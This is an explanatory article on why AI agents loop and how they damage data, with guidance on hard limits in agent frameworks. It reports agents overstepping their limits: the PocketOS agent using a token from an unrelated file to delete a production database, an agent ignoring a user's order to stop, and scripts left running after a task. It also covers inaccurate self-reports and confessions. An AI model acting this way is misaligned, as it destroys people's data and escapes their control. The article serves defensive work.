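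All these rates depend on what counts as a loop. If ten repeats of a ten-token sequence had counted, OpenThinker3-1.5B's rate would have been 84 per cent instead of 30. The researchers read the extra cases and found that nearly all were false alarms, such as a formula that the solution needed several times.

### Why a higher temperature is only a partial remedy

All nine models looped at low temperatures, and less as the temperature rose. Most developers of reasoning models therefore recommend a fairly high setting. The example with five hard actions shows what the setting can do. Treating each action as one token and keeping the earlier assumptions, the formula for temperature gives:

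| Temperature | Probability of the easy action | Probability of the right action | Expected tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | no end |
| 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.10 | 9.6 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 7.1 |
| 2 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 6.5 |

Raising the temperature helps most when it starts very low. Further increases help little, because even an extremely high temperature can only make all six actions equally likely, and the agent would still need six tries on average. Changing the temperature adds no information about which action is right. In a real model, a higher temperature also makes nonsensical tokens more likely.

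A higher temperature is a good remedy if the model has nearly learned the right probabilities. If it hasn't, the loop becomes a long detour. In their experiments with maps, Pipis and colleagues also trained a network on walks that sometimes tried a wrong branch at the junction. At T = 1, its walks averaged 67.4 tokens, compared with 24.6 for a perfect learner, and it reached the goal in only 72 per cent of tests. In the version with small recurring errors, the trained network's walks were about as long as a perfect learner's (29.6 and 29.9 tokens). On the AIME problems too, the students' responses remained longer than the teacher's at high temperatures.

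(The researchers later retrained the small networks because a reader had found a fault in how they prepared the data, so older copies of the paper give different figures for the maps. The AIME results did not change.)

Some loops survive a high temperature. Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Circular Reasoning*, wrote 700 problems that tend to provoke loops, such as calculating a square root to hundreds of digits or listing the moves for a Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. They counted loops of digits and loops of whole sentences separately. These are the percentages for two of the models:

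| Model and type of loop | T = 0.1 | T = 0.6 | T = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, sentences | 61.4 | 44.9 | 3.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, digits | 30.6 | 17.1 | 14.9 |
| Phi-4-reasoning, sentences | 33.4 | 13.4 | 9.0 |
| Phi-4-reasoning, digits | 19.7 | 27.8 | 38.9 |

The higher temperatures removed most of the sentence loops but only about half of the first model's digit loops, and Phi-4-reasoning's digit loops doubled. The settings also differed in how many candidate tokens the program could draw from, so temperature may not explain the whole change. All these runs had a mild repetition penalty, which makes tokens already in the text less likely, but it evidently didn't prevent the loops.

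A larger model is not a dependable remedy either. Duan and colleagues found no significant link between looping and model size. This seems to contradict Pipis and colleagues, but the Duan figures differ by model family. At T = 0.1, the Qwen models trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions looped in 92 per cent of cases at 7 billion parameters, 76 per cent at 14 billion and 67 per cent at 32 billion, which agrees with the AIME results. The Qwen3 models looped slightly more often as size rose, in 36 per cent of cases at 8 billion parameters, 37 per cent at 14 billion and 40 per cent at 32 billion.

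The strongest commercial models in the study, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 (both from 2025), did much better. They looped on about 5 to 7 per cent of the 700 problems, almost always in digits, and on none of the 2025 AIME problems.

### How repetition reinforces itself

The estimate of seven tries assumed that the probabilities stay the same on every visit. But a model that has repeated itself often becomes more likely to do so again, which makes the estimate too low.

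Researchers knew about this well before there were agents. In *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) took sentences from Wikipedia and books, and strings of random words, and repeated each one 100 times in the input of a 750-million-parameter model. After one repetition, more than 90 per cent of the tokens were more probable than they had been the first time. The probabilities kept rising until they levelled off, even for the random words. The effect was strongest for sentences with a high initial probability, which are the kind that greedy decoding produces.

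A small share of looping examples in the training data may be enough to cause this. Pipis and colleagues replaced one in every thousand training walks with an endless loop. The network's probability of jumping back still started at about 0.3, much as before, but it approached 1 the longer the network looped. In one version of the map, at a temperature of 0.2, the average number of jumps back rose from 6 to 34.

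A stronger model can get caught in a loop that a weaker one started. On the problem about numbers divisible by 22, QwQ-32B corrected its student's mistake every time it took over at the first contradiction. When it took over after the student had been looping for some time, all five of its greedy continuations looped too. This is only one example, but it suggests that switching an agent to a better model mid-run may fail if the new model receives the whole repetitive record.

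Duan and colleagues found that before a loop's wording repeated, the model was often already making the same points in different words, in sentences that began with "Wait" or "But". *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes a small test of Qwen3-0.6B on school mathematics in which the failures at low temperature kept returning to similar internal states but never ended in exact repetition. Software that only looks for identical text will catch such a loop late or not at all.

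Once the wording repeated, the models in *Circular Reasoning* gave increasing weight to their most recent tokens, which by then were copies of earlier ones. Duan and colleagues believe this keeps the loop going. They found that the two occur together, but stopping a loop by changing the weight given to those tokens would be stronger evidence.

They also built a detector that reads the model's internal state after each sentence. It warned of 64 to 76 per cent of the sentence loops, on average more than a thousand tokens ahead, but it also raised a false alarm on 24 to 34 per cent of normal responses. Most people who run an agent on a commercial model couldn't use it because they have no access to that state.

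A simpler measure was to interrupt the loop with the sentence "Conclude now and provide the answer." In loops of digits, 58 to 80 per cent of responses, depending on the model, then finished their reasoning within 4,000 tokens, whether or not their answers were right.

### From repeated text to repeated actions

Nearly all of this evidence is about open models repeating text within a single reply. It does not show how often the strongest agents of 2026 repeat an action, or why. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), which tested agents with access to email and files, notes that many newer models have overcome the older kind of repetition. The agents it tested still got into long conversational loops that used up resources.

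Proposition 3.1 could also apply to actions, since a command is a string of tokens. But an agent receives a result after each action, and a new result changes the prompt for the next decision. It is less clear whether self-reinforcement applies to actions. If it did, a record of an earlier call should make the model more likely to repeat it, but Chen and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B repeated a call far less often with the record in the prompt than without it. However, they tested only one recent call, and twenty identical calls in a row might have a different effect.

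The rates aren't comparable either, because the papers use different thresholds. Chen and colleagues count a single repeated call, while Pipis and colleagues require 20 occurrences of the same text. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) counts the same call with the same details in three or more consecutive turns, and reports this in 12.4 per cent of one model's samples. Another model got stuck while trying to give up. It wrote that it was giving up because the system did not respond, issued a command to give up, and then did exactly the same in the next turn.

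*Probing an Embodied LLM* is one of the few studies that examined what made repeated actions more or less common. OpenAI's o1 tried to open the Lockbox puzzle by choosing which of four joints a robot arm should move, with at most 20 moves per attempt. It succeeded in eight of ten attempts whether it received camera images or an exact description of the joints. It reached that success rate after 11 moves with ordinary colour images and after 15 with the exact description, even though it misjudged the outcomes of its moves far more often with the images (22 per cent against 5).

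The researchers suspected that the mistakes were helping. They gave GPT-4o a simulated version of the puzzle and, after a set share of its moves (from none to 60 per cent), reported the opposite of what had happened. With accurate reports, it solved the puzzle in 23 per cent of attempts, and about 80 per cent of attempts contained an action loop. With 40 per cent of the reports reversed, it succeeded nearly three times as often, and loops were about a quarter less common. The false reports may have acted somewhat like a higher temperature, making the next choice less predictable without improving the reasoning.

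The link between fewer loops and more success is weaker than it looks. The study counted a loop whenever a sequence of three or more actions occurred twice in an attempt. An attempt that succeeds early has less time for repeats, so some of the correlation is built into the measure. Four joints also allow only 64 sequences of three moves, so even random choices would often repeat one within 20 moves. The researchers acknowledge that both models are out of date and that they tested only one puzzle.

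Nobody should deliberately give an agent false results, especially one that can delete files. A harness can instead vary the prompt with true information, such as a list of what the agent has not yet tried.

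## Judging what an agent can damage without meaning harm

A loop mostly costs money and time. An agent can also destroy files that people need, and it can do so while working on the very task its user set. This kind of damage comes about in four ways:

- An agent repeats a harmless action until the total becomes costly.
- It starts a process, such as a script, that keeps running after the task has ended.
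- It deletes or disables something because it is an obstacle to the task.
- It runs a suitable command on the wrong target.

An agent can do damage without meaning harm. In the invented run, the agent deleted three drafts because it was trying to produce a better one. The same thing happens with real data when the prompt leaves out a fact about the agent's environment, such as what else depends on a database or where a folder actually points.

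Misuse differs from unintended damage because a person wants the harm and uses the agent to cause it. Deliberate deception is also different, because the agent gives false information in order to mislead people. A false report alone doesn't prove deception. In 2023, AutoGPT falsely reported using feedback from testers who did not exist, but nothing suggests that the report served to hide anything. The cause of the harm affects which safeguards are useful. Checking who gives an agent its instructions helps against misuse, but in most of the cases below the instructions were harmless and came from the rightful user.

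Agents can also harm outsiders. According to OpenAI's incident report of August 2026, agents the company was testing in July broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

*Agent-Inflicted Damage*, a study by the data security vendor Cyera, counts 188 cases in which agents harmed companies without any attacker. According to RIAMO's *ИИ-агенты навредили компаниям в 188 случаях без взлома*, a Russian news report on the study, the researchers reviewed 7,246 public reports from September 2023 to May 2026 and found 344 incidents at companies. They recorded actual damage in 137 cases, including 65 in which agents deleted data. The agent almost always had access to a command line or a code repository and did not ask for confirmation before running dangerous commands.

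These counts cover only published incidents, so they don't show what share of runs end in damage. The cause can also be disputed. In October 2026 a Swedish newspaper reported that an agent had erased the finished edit of a reality series, *The Challenge Sverige*. Digital Trends' *A TV show’s entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent* says the broadcaster blamed human factors and a failed backup but did not rule out AI involvement.

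### Messages without end

*Agents of Chaos*, published in February 2026, is the fullest record of harmless actions adding up to damage. For two weeks, twenty researchers tried to provoke failures in a handful of agents that ran day and night on OpenClaw, an open-source program for running agents. Each agent had its own virtual machine, exchanged messages by email and Discord, and could run commands without restriction. Two of the agents, Ash and Flux, used the open model Kimi K2.5.

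The first apparent loop was a false alarm. Agents seemed to be answering each other endlessly, and their owner panicked and shut Flux down. It turned out that a user had been stepping in every few messages to make them write more. Anyone watching agents for loops can make this mistake, because a long exchange looks much the same whether or not a person keeps prompting it.

The incident led the researchers to try to cause a loop on purpose. They tried four times, each time with instructions from someone who did not own the agents.

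They first told Ash to check its file system repeatedly for recently changed files until it found none. Ash found one changed file, waited about three minutes while checking at longer and longer intervals, declared the file system stable and stopped.

The second attempt was harder to finish. Ash had to write the time of its latest check into a file and also watch that file for signs that it was out of date, so every check changed the file it was checking. Instead of repeating the checks itself, Ash wrote two shell scripts (small programs that run operating-system commands), one to update the file and one to monitor it. It started both in the background and reported "Setup Complete!" Neither script had a stopping condition. When the user asked what would happen with ten such files, Ash correctly listed wasted resources and processes that would be hard to kill later. But it left the two scripts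 running and offered to build a version that could handle more files.

In the third attempt, Ash contacted Flux to compare notes on recent projects. Flux saw its own Discord messages tagged with its user ID and treated them as messages from a second copy of itself. It began posting its source code publicly to compare with the supposed copy. Ash described the mistake accurately but did nothing about it. After about six minutes, Flux resolved the confusion and ended the conversation.

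The long exchange came from the fourth attempt. The researcher told Ash and Flux to answer each other's messages with their thoughts and a follow-up question, and gave them an opening question about how agents coordinate. The agents exchanged messages for at least nine days and had used about 60,000 tokens by the time the researchers wrote the paper. The agents also designed a coordination protocol without being told to, and Flux set up a scheduled job to check for new messages from Ash indefinitely.

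This is weaker evidence of spontaneous looping than it may seem, because the instructions already called for a loop. If every reply has to include a question and every question needs a reply, no message can be the last. The researcher gave these instructions to waste resources, so this is also a case of misuse. But an owner could give the same instructions innocently, and neither agent ended the exchange in nine days.

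At 2023 GPT-4 prices, 60,000 tokens would have cost only $1.80 to $3.60, whereas Xiao estimated about $830 for a single night of looping. A loop's cost depends on how fast it runs as well as how long it lasts.

In another test in the same study, a researcher asked two agents to remember all their conversations with her, and each started a file that grew with every exchange. She then sent more than ten emails in a row, each with an attachment of about 10 megabytes, until the owner confirmed that the mail server was overloaded. No single email was harmful, and the agents did not tell their owner that they were using up the storage.

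### Processes that outlast the task

Ash's scripts and Flux's scheduled job were a different problem from the conversation. Once a script is running, the operating system keeps it going, even if the agent has declared the task complete. A limit on steps or tokens won't end a script like Ash's, because the script uses neither. The user sees a finished task while the machine is still at work. (How to find and end such leftovers is part of "Stopping a run and confirming that it has stopped".)

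A background process does more harm if it deletes files. In *Claude deleted my one week work!*, a post on Google's developer forum, Saw_Moe quotes an agent that had tried to delete one conflicting folder from a web project. The agent said the delete command had been running for more than 16 minutes and had removed all the source code. It wrote that the command "went rogue", but this doesn't explain the loss, since a delete command removes whatever is in its target. If that time is correct, someone could have noticed the command while it was running, though the files may have been deleted in the first few seconds. Google's staff apologised and passed the case on for investigation, so the thread does not establish the cause.

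The CyberSec Guru's *Anatomy of a Catastrophe* describes a worse case, again based on one user's report. On 19 July 2026 Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was clearing a cache (a store of temporary data) for a project of the Mythic Society, a heritage organisation in Bengaluru. Its delete command contained a placeholder for the folder's name, but the computer filled it in too early and left it blank, so the command became an instruction to delete everything in the file system.

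The deletion ran in the background for about four minutes and reached the user's Windows drives. According to the article, the agent tried to stop it, but a safety filter twice blocked the attempt as interference with running work. The user shut the system down by hand after losing about 15 per cent of the society's archive. The article also claims that the deletion gained administrator rights while it ran. Deleting files does not grant those rights, so the article's technical details may be unreliable.

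### Removing an obstacle: PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the company's production database, which its customers were using. The founder, Jer Crane, gave his account the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

The agent was the code editor Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6. During a routine job in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, it hit a credential mismatch: a login or key was not the one the system expected. To get past this, it set out to delete a volume (a cloud storage disk). It searched for an access token, which works as a password for programs, found one in an unrelated file and used it to send a single request to Railway, the company that hosted the data. The volume held the production database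 and its recent backups. According to Crane, the deletion took nine seconds.

Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything. Deleting a faulty test volume and creating a new one can be a sensible repair if the volume contains nothing of value, but this one contained live data. The token covered the whole account, and the request took effect immediately. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and wrote that he had not known it could do anything else.

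Railway has confirmed the main facts of the case. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes for the company that the agent found a token on the user's machine, that its request deleted the volume immediately, and that nobody had told it to delete a database.

The two sides disagree about who was responsible. Crane claimed that every Railway token gave full access and that customers could not create narrower ones. Abdelwahab listed narrower tokens, including some for a single project, but conceded that the token creation process did not make the choice obvious. Crane also blamed Cursor, whose advertised guardrails had not prevented the deletion. IBTimes UK's *Startup Says AI Agent Went Rogue, Deleted Database, and Broke Live Systems* (2026) noted that other people thought user error was possible.

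Railway's staff already knew that such requests took effect at once. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's forum, a customer asked the company to restore a volume that had disappeared on 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion. An employee replied that deletion through the programming interface was immediate and permanent. The 48-hour recovery period applied only to deletions through the web dashboard.

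Crane's first post was too pessimistic about the backups. He had restored a three-month-old copy and spent the Saturday helping customers reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. But Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site, and by 27 April it had recovered the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Railway then applied its 48-hour delay to deletions made through the programming interface as well, so if an agent makes the same mistake again, the customer has two days to undo it.

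*Agents of Chaos* describes a similar, smaller case. A researcher emailed the agent Ash a made-up password to keep secret, and later asked it to delete the email. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so it asked for approval to use what it called the "nuclear" option. The researcher, who did not own the account, approved this twice. Ash then wiped its own email setup and reported that the secret was gone. The email was still in the mailbox on the provider's website, and the owner had to reinstall the mail software.

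### Why a confession is not an explanation

When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the database, it answered that it had guessed instead of checking and had "violated every principle" in its instructions. Crane presented this answer as the agent's testimony, but The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* advised caution because some of the details came from the chatbot itself.

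The caution is justified because a model produces an explanation the same way it produces any other text, by choosing likely tokens given the prompt. When the prompt contains a record of a deleted database, a list of rules and a question from the person who lost the data, an admission of guilt is a likely continuation, whatever caused the deletion.

The model can compare the record with the rules, and a reader can check the result. But the model has no reliable access to the computation that produced the earlier command, so "I guessed" is not evidence of its reasons. The list of broken rules is also imprecise. One rule that the agent quoted forbade destructive commands in Git, the program developers use to keep earlier versions of their code, but the request to Railway was not a Git command.

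An agent's account of its own mistake can also be wrong about the facts. Landymore recalls in *Google's AI Deletes User's Entire Hard Drive, Issues Groveling Apology* that in the summer of 2025, an agent from the software company Replit deleted a business owner's database. The agent wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking" and had destroyed months of work, but the owner later recovered the data. Anyone investigating why an agent deleted something should start with the commands it ran and the prompt it had at the time.

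### A suitable command on the wrong target

Landymore's main story, from December 2025, is about Google Antigravity, a program for writing software with agents. A user building an app wanted to restart a server, and the agent proposed deleting the project's cache first. Afterwards, the user's entire D: drive was empty. The agent wrote that its command appeared to have targeted the top of the drive instead of the project folder.

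That is plausible, but the account of the incident comes from one Reddit user's post and video, and the explanation of its cause comes from the agent's own text. Landymore quotes no response from Google. The user did not get the data back.

A command from the same month is better evidence of how this can happen. On his blog, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes the command Claude Code ran when it deleted most of a user's Mac: `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`. It names three project folders and then `~/`, which stands for the user's whole home folder. The command is valid, so software that checks only for syntax errors would let it through.

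OpenAI admitted to a similar fault in July 2026, when the company's Thibault Sottiaux described a handful of reports of GPT-5.6 unexpectedly deleting files (quoted in Willison, 2026). Most often, the model had tried to change the home folder setting to point to a temporary folder, then deleted the real home folder by what Sottiaux called "an honest mistake". In these cases, users had typically given Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, full access without a sandbox (an isolated area that limits what a program can reach).

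In September 2026, a developer lost 48,218 files to Claude Code, which addressed him as Craig. The published accounts, including TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, are based on his Reddit post, which is no longer online. He had given the agent eleven repair jobs on software for analysing stock-options data. It was supposed to make copies, work on those and leave the live files alone.

Ten jobs went smoothly. The last one needed a fresh "mirror", a copy of the project for testing, but the project's own script could not refresh the old mirror in place. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* explains that the agent so wrote a script to delete the old mirror. The plan was reasonable, because the 7,332 ordinary files in the old mirror were meant to be deleted.

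The old mirror also contained 614 junctions, which are Windows folders that look ordinary but lead to another place on the computer. These led to the live files. According to Centrum.cz's *AI dostala přístup k počítači*, the script had a safeguard against following symbolic links, a similar kind of pointer, but it did not cover junctions. TechRadar instead reports that the script protected the junctions themselves but not the folders beneath them. The script removed 55,550 files in 103 seconds, and all but the 7,332 were live.

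The script also deleted most of the project's local Git history. Git could still list 7,221 file paths but could no longer restore their contents. Craig had no up-to-date copy elsewhere and admitted he had not been using GitHub properly. Most of the Reddit commenters blamed him for that more than they blamed the agent.

The agent reported the damage at once, in a message that began "Craig — stop and read this." That is some evidence that it wasn't trying to hide the damage, but the report came too late to save anything.

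Plain errors of this kind need a different check from the misplaced initiative at PocketOS. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages* makes the same distinction in its account of William Baude, a law professor in Chicago. In November 2026, he asked Claude to update the page numbers in some old lecture notes and went to lunch. He returned to find a message saying that Claude had accidentally deleted his current syllabus and a year of notes.

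If an agent asks "May I delete this volume?", a person can see that deletion was never part of the job. But the user in the Antigravity case expected the agent to delete a cache and could have approved the command without noticing the wrong path. An approval prompt therefore has to show the exact target. ("Deciding when the agent must ask a person" deals with this.)

### How much time a person has to react

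The agent removed 55,550 files in 103 seconds, or about 540 a second. If Craig had been watching and had pressed stop after ten seconds, about 5,400 files would already have been gone, assuming a steady rate. To keep the loss below 100 files, he would have had to react in less than a fifth of a second. At PocketOS, a single request did all the damage, so stopping the agent after it sent that request would not have helped.

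A cap on steps would not have helped either, because the agent deleted Craig's files with one script, and running that script would count as a single step.

By comparison, the conversation between Ash and Flux used 60,000 tokens in nine days, or about 280 an hour. An owner who stopped it ten hours late would have wasted another 2,800 tokens, costing at most 17 cents at 2023 GPT-4 prices.

A person or a program can stop a loop after it has started, and the delay only adds extra rounds, so safeguards against loops can wait for evidence that something is wrong. A safeguard against irreversible actions has to work before anything has gone wrong, either by denying the agent the necessary access or by making it wait for a person's approval. If a loop contains an irreversible action, such as deleting the only copy of a draft, the agent must not be able to take that action without approval, even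 in the first round.

Testing an agent on a small scale and then watching it closely is not a substitute for judging what it can damage. According to TechRadar, Summer Yue, a safety researcher at Meta, tested an OpenClaw agent on a small practice inbox in February 2026, and it worked as intended. On her real inbox, it began deleting and archiving hundreds of emails and continued even though she told it to stop.

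Whether an agent's deletion can be undone depends both on the command and on whether a copy exists that the deletion didn't reach. Craig had no such copy and lost his files for good. PocketOS and Baude did, so PocketOS had its data back after about three days and Baude recovered his documents from Dropbox. Before leaving an agent alone with anything valuable, its user should make sure that such a copy exists and that the agent can't delete it.

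## Setting limits that end a run

A *hard limit*, such as AutoGPT's "--continuous-limit", is a cap on steps, time, tokens or money that the harness enforces regardless of what the model outputs. It is simple because the harness doesn't have to judge whether the agent is stuck (see "Checking whether the agent is still making progress"), but it ends every run that reaches it, even one that was a step away from finishing. Each kind of limit also misses some problems, so an agent normally needs several kinds.

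### Steps

A cap on steps ends any loop that keeps returning to the model, whatever the cause. It does not stop anything that runs within a single step, such as the script that deleted Craig's files.

Most developers set this cap through a framework, a library that supplies a ready-made harness. Frameworks use similar names for different counts, and some have no cap until the developer sets one:

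| Software | Setting | What it counts | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | `recursion_limit` | Super-steps (explained below) | 25 |
| OpenAI's Agents SDK | `max_turns` | Model calls, each with the actions that follow | 10 |
| Anthropic's Agent SDK | `max_turns` | Model calls, each with the actions that follow | None |
| GitHub's Copilot CLI | `--max-autopilot-continues` | Steps the agent takes without the user | None |
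| LangChain's call limiter | `run_limit` | Model calls in one run | None |

LangGraph, LangChain's agent framework, represents an agent as a graph whose nodes are pieces of work, such as calling the model or running a tool. A *super-step* is one round in which nodes run. LangChain's JavaScript documentation and its 2025 Python guide both give a default limit of 25 super-steps. If the model and its tools have separate nodes, each step of the agent takes two super-steps, so the default allows only about 12 steps. Nodes that run in parallel share one super-step, as LangChain's *How to control graph recursion limit* shows with a small example. LangGraph can also run the same node in parallel for every item in a list, so a single super-step could contain hundreds of model calls.

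OpenAI's SDK (a toolkit for building agents) raises an error when a run exceeds the limit set by `max_turns`. OpenAI's *Runner* reference shows the default as a named constant, and Tessl, a third-party registry, lists its value as 10. *When Agents Do Not Stop* mentions two similar settings: `max_iterations` in LangChain's older agents and `max_iter` in the CrewAI framework.

An agent built on Anthropic's SDK runs until the model finishes, unless a limit is set. Anthropic considers this fine for well-defined tasks, but warns that a request like "improve this codebase" can run for a long time. Copilot CLI, a command-line coding agent, has an "autopilot" mode that doesn't wait for the user after each step. GitHub recommends a cap especially for scripts, where nobody is there to intervene, and its sample command sets the cap at 10. The same command lets the agent use every tool and file path,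 so the cap is the only restriction it sets.

A cap can also end a run just after the work is done. In an example from Anthropic, an agent takes four turns to run some failing tests, read two files, edit one, rerun the tests successfully and write a closing message. With a cap of three, the fix would be in place, but the run would end in an error with no closing message. When a limit ends a run, the user should check the files before assuming that the agent failed.

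Software sometimes ignores the limit a developer sets. In the LangChain forum post *Increasing recursion limit on deployment*, rkauf reports that a limit of 100 worked on a local machine, but the deployed application still stopped at 25. A limit can also be too low for the software to accept. LangChain's *RECURSION_LIMIT_FLOOR* describes a check that rejects any value below 25 and uses another setting or the default instead. A developer can test the limit by replacing the model with a few lines of code that always request the same harmless action. The test should run on the system where the agent will work.

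### Elapsed time

A time limit stops commands that hang and agents that do very little but never finish. A one-day limit would have ended the conversation between Ash and Flux after about 6,700 tokens, while a cap of a million tokens would have let it run for months. Time limits do little to prevent fast damage, such as the loss of Craig's files, because few people would set a limit under two minutes.

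An agent needs a timeout for each action and a deadline for the whole run. OpenAI's *Running agents* describes an error that ends the run when a tool exceeds its timeout. Temporal's *LangGraph integration* lets developers set a timeout for each node. But a loop of two-second searches never triggers a 30-second action timeout, so only the deadline would end it.

If the harness checks the deadline only between steps, it can't interrupt a command that never returns, so a separate program should enforce the deadline. Its clock should pause while the agent waits for a person to reply, because a slow reply could otherwise use up the whole time limit. Ending the harness may still leave background scripts running (see "Stopping a run and confirming that it has stopped").

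### Tokens and money

A step limit is a poor way to control spending, because later steps usually cost more than early ones. Suppose each step adds 2,000 tokens to the history and the harness resends the whole history every time. Step k then reads 2,000·k tokens, and a run of n steps reads

2,000·(1 + 2 + … + n) = 2,000·n(n + 1)/2 tokens.

This comes to 650,000 tokens at 25 steps and 10.1 million at 100. At an assumed price of $3 per million tokens, the shorter run costs $1.95 and the longer one $30.30, so four times as many steps cost more than fifteen times as much. A budget of one million tokens lasts 31 steps, and ten million lasts only 99.

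Caching lowers the cost. The provider stores its work on the part of the prompt that hasn't changed and charges less for reading it again. Suppose each step adds 2,000 tokens at full price and reads all earlier tokens from the cache at a tenth of that price. Then n steps cost as much as 2,000·n + 100·n(n − 1) full-price tokens.

The harness can also summarise older history. Suppose it replaces the history with a 2,000-token summary after every ten steps. The last column of this table includes the tokens that the model reads in order to write the summaries:

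| Steps | Whole history, no cache | Whole history, cached (full-price equivalent) | Summary every ten steps, no cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 650,000 | 110,000 | 322,000 |
| 100 | 10,100,000 | 1,190,000 | 1,476,000 |
| 400 | 160,400,000 | 16,760,000 | 6,036,000 |

With caching, token use still grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. With summaries, it grows by about 150,000 tokens for every ten steps, so summarising is cheaper in very long runs. However, a summarised history never fills the context window, so a loop that would eventually have run out of room can continue indefinitely. Summaries can also cause loops, as they did for Qwen3-8B.

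The most direct protection is a spending cap, such as `max_budget_usd` in Anthropic's SDK. Anthropic calls setting a budget a good default for agents in real use. The software checks the total only after each response arrives, because the cost of a response isn't available before then. If responses late in a run cost $0.50 each, spending under a $10 cap can reach nearly $10.50, plus whatever any helper agents spend before they stop.

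The money cap can also stop an agent that the turn limit would let continue. If another message from the user is waiting when the agent reaches `max_turns`, the software starts a new count for that message, but the spending total carries over. The cap covers only the price of model use, so if the agent rents a server, the rent doesn't count towards the $10.

### Retries of one tool

An agent that keeps retrying a failing command can use up its whole step limit on one broken tool. A limit on retries stops this early and leaves the remaining steps for other work. But it may miss a loop that moves between tools, like the cycle of creating, analysing and deleting in the invented run, where every action succeeded.

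LangChain can cap calls to a named tool, either in one run or across a thread (a conversation that can include several runs). Both caps are off by default. They count every call, so an agent that has to read forty files would exceed a cap of twenty without any errors. For broken tools, a count of consecutive failures is more useful. LangChain's default behaviour at the cap is "continue", so this setting doesn't replace a limit on the run.

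Retries multiply when several layers of software make them. If a tool tries each failed request three times, and the harness runs the tool three times for each of the model's three calls, the server receives 27 requests. It is better to let one layer handle retries and turn them off in the others.

A timeout doesn't prove that an action failed. For example, a bank may have made a payment even though its reply never arrived, so a retry would pay twice. An agent should therefore automatically retry only actions that are safe to repeat, such as reading a file.

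### Depth of delegation

An agent may hand parts of its task to other agents, which may start more agents themselves. A depth limit caps the length of this chain. Bubble's *Infinite recursion protection* does the same for ordinary automated workflows. The app's owner sets a maximum depth, and the platform terminates any workflow scheduled beyond it.

A depth limit doesn't restrict how many agents run at each level. If every agent starts three others and the harness allows three levels below the first agent, there can be 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 agents. With a limit of 25 steps each, they can take 1,000 steps in total without exceeding either limit.

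Two agents can also pass a task back and forth without the chain getting any deeper. In OpenAI's SDK, such a *handoff* stays within the same run, so `max_turns` still ends it. Ash and Flux exchanged messages as equals, so a depth limit would not have stopped their conversation.

A budget that all the agents share works better than separate allowances. Anthropic's spending cap includes the cost of helper agents. Once spending reaches the cap, recent versions of the software don't start new helpers and stop those still working in the background.

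### When a limit does not cover the loop

A limit in an agent's code can fail to end a loop because it applies to the wrong part of the code. *When Agents Do Not Stop* looked for such faults in 6,549 agent projects on GitHub. It defines an *infinite agentic loop* as a failure in which a path through the agent's program loops back and keeps triggering model calls, tools or other agents, with no effective stopping condition. This is a fault in the program, whereas an action loop is something an agent does in a particular run. An agent with the fault may finish every task normally until a run in which the model doesn't stop by itself.

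The researchers built a tool, IAL-Scan, that analyzes an agent's code without running it. It translates code written for eight frameworks into a common form and graphs which operations can lead to which. It then looks for closed paths that can repeatedly call a model or tool, or make the history grow, and checks whether a limit covers the whole path. The tool found 340 candidates, which GPT-5.5 reduced to 74 findings. Two of the researchers checked each finding by hand and confirmed 68 failures in 47 projects.

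Each failure belongs to one of six patterns:

| Pattern | Failures | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| An error or rejected result leads to another try, without a cap | 17 | 10 |
| The model keeps requesting tools, without a cap | 16 | 11 |
| Several agents converse, without a cap on turns | 14 | 13 |
| A workflow returns to an earlier stage, without an effective cap | 9 | 8 |
| Messages re-enter the agent, without a cap | 7 | 2 |
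| A runner, delegation or an evaluator sends work back | 5 | 4 |

The causes overlap, so these figures add up to more than 68:

| Cause | Failures | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| No strong limit on the repeated path | 68 | 47 |
| A tool's result decides whether to retry | 28 | 18 |
| The model's output decides when to stop | 26 | 19 |
| The path has no exit | 23 | 17 |
| A workflow contains a cycle with no verified limit | 21 | 15 |
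| The history or other stored state grows with each round | 19 | 14 |
| A tool starts the agent again | 17 | 11 |

A limit on an inner loop doesn't end the outer one, as code from the project Bisheng shows. The outer loop calls the model again as long as its replies end in a request for tools, and the inner loop goes through the requests in each reply. If a request is for a web search, the code adds it to the history. If it is for anything else, the code reaches a `break` command, which ends only the inner loop.

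The `break` ends only the inner loop. The reply ended in a request for tools, so the outer loop calls the model again. If the first request in the reply was not for a web search, the code has added nothing to the history, and the model receives the same prompt again.

Suppose the developer now limits the inner loop to five searches. The code will handle at most five searches from each reply, but nothing limits the number of replies. A limit that ends the run has to count model calls in the outer loop.

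Attempts to repair a bad output can also loop indefinitely. An assistant published by NVIDIA checks whether the model has returned an empty reply. If it has, the assistant adds the message "Respond with a real output." to the history and calls the model again, with no limit on the number of retries.

The 47 projects are only 0.7 per cent of those examined, but that figure isn't the share of agents that loop. IAL-Scan inspects code, so the study doesn't show whether any of the 68 faults ever caused a loop in use, or what one cost. The study also excludes loops that can be recognised only from the meaning of the agent's work. IAL-Scan would pass the invented agent that keeps rewriting its report if its harness had a suitable cap, however many drafts the agent threw away before reaching the cap.

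The count of faults is also incomplete, because the researchers found seven more when they checked the alerts from two other AI-based methods. When they repeated the analysis, GPT-5.5 discarded some of the genuine failures, leaving 64 and then 60 of the 68. The tool handles only Python and the eight frameworks.

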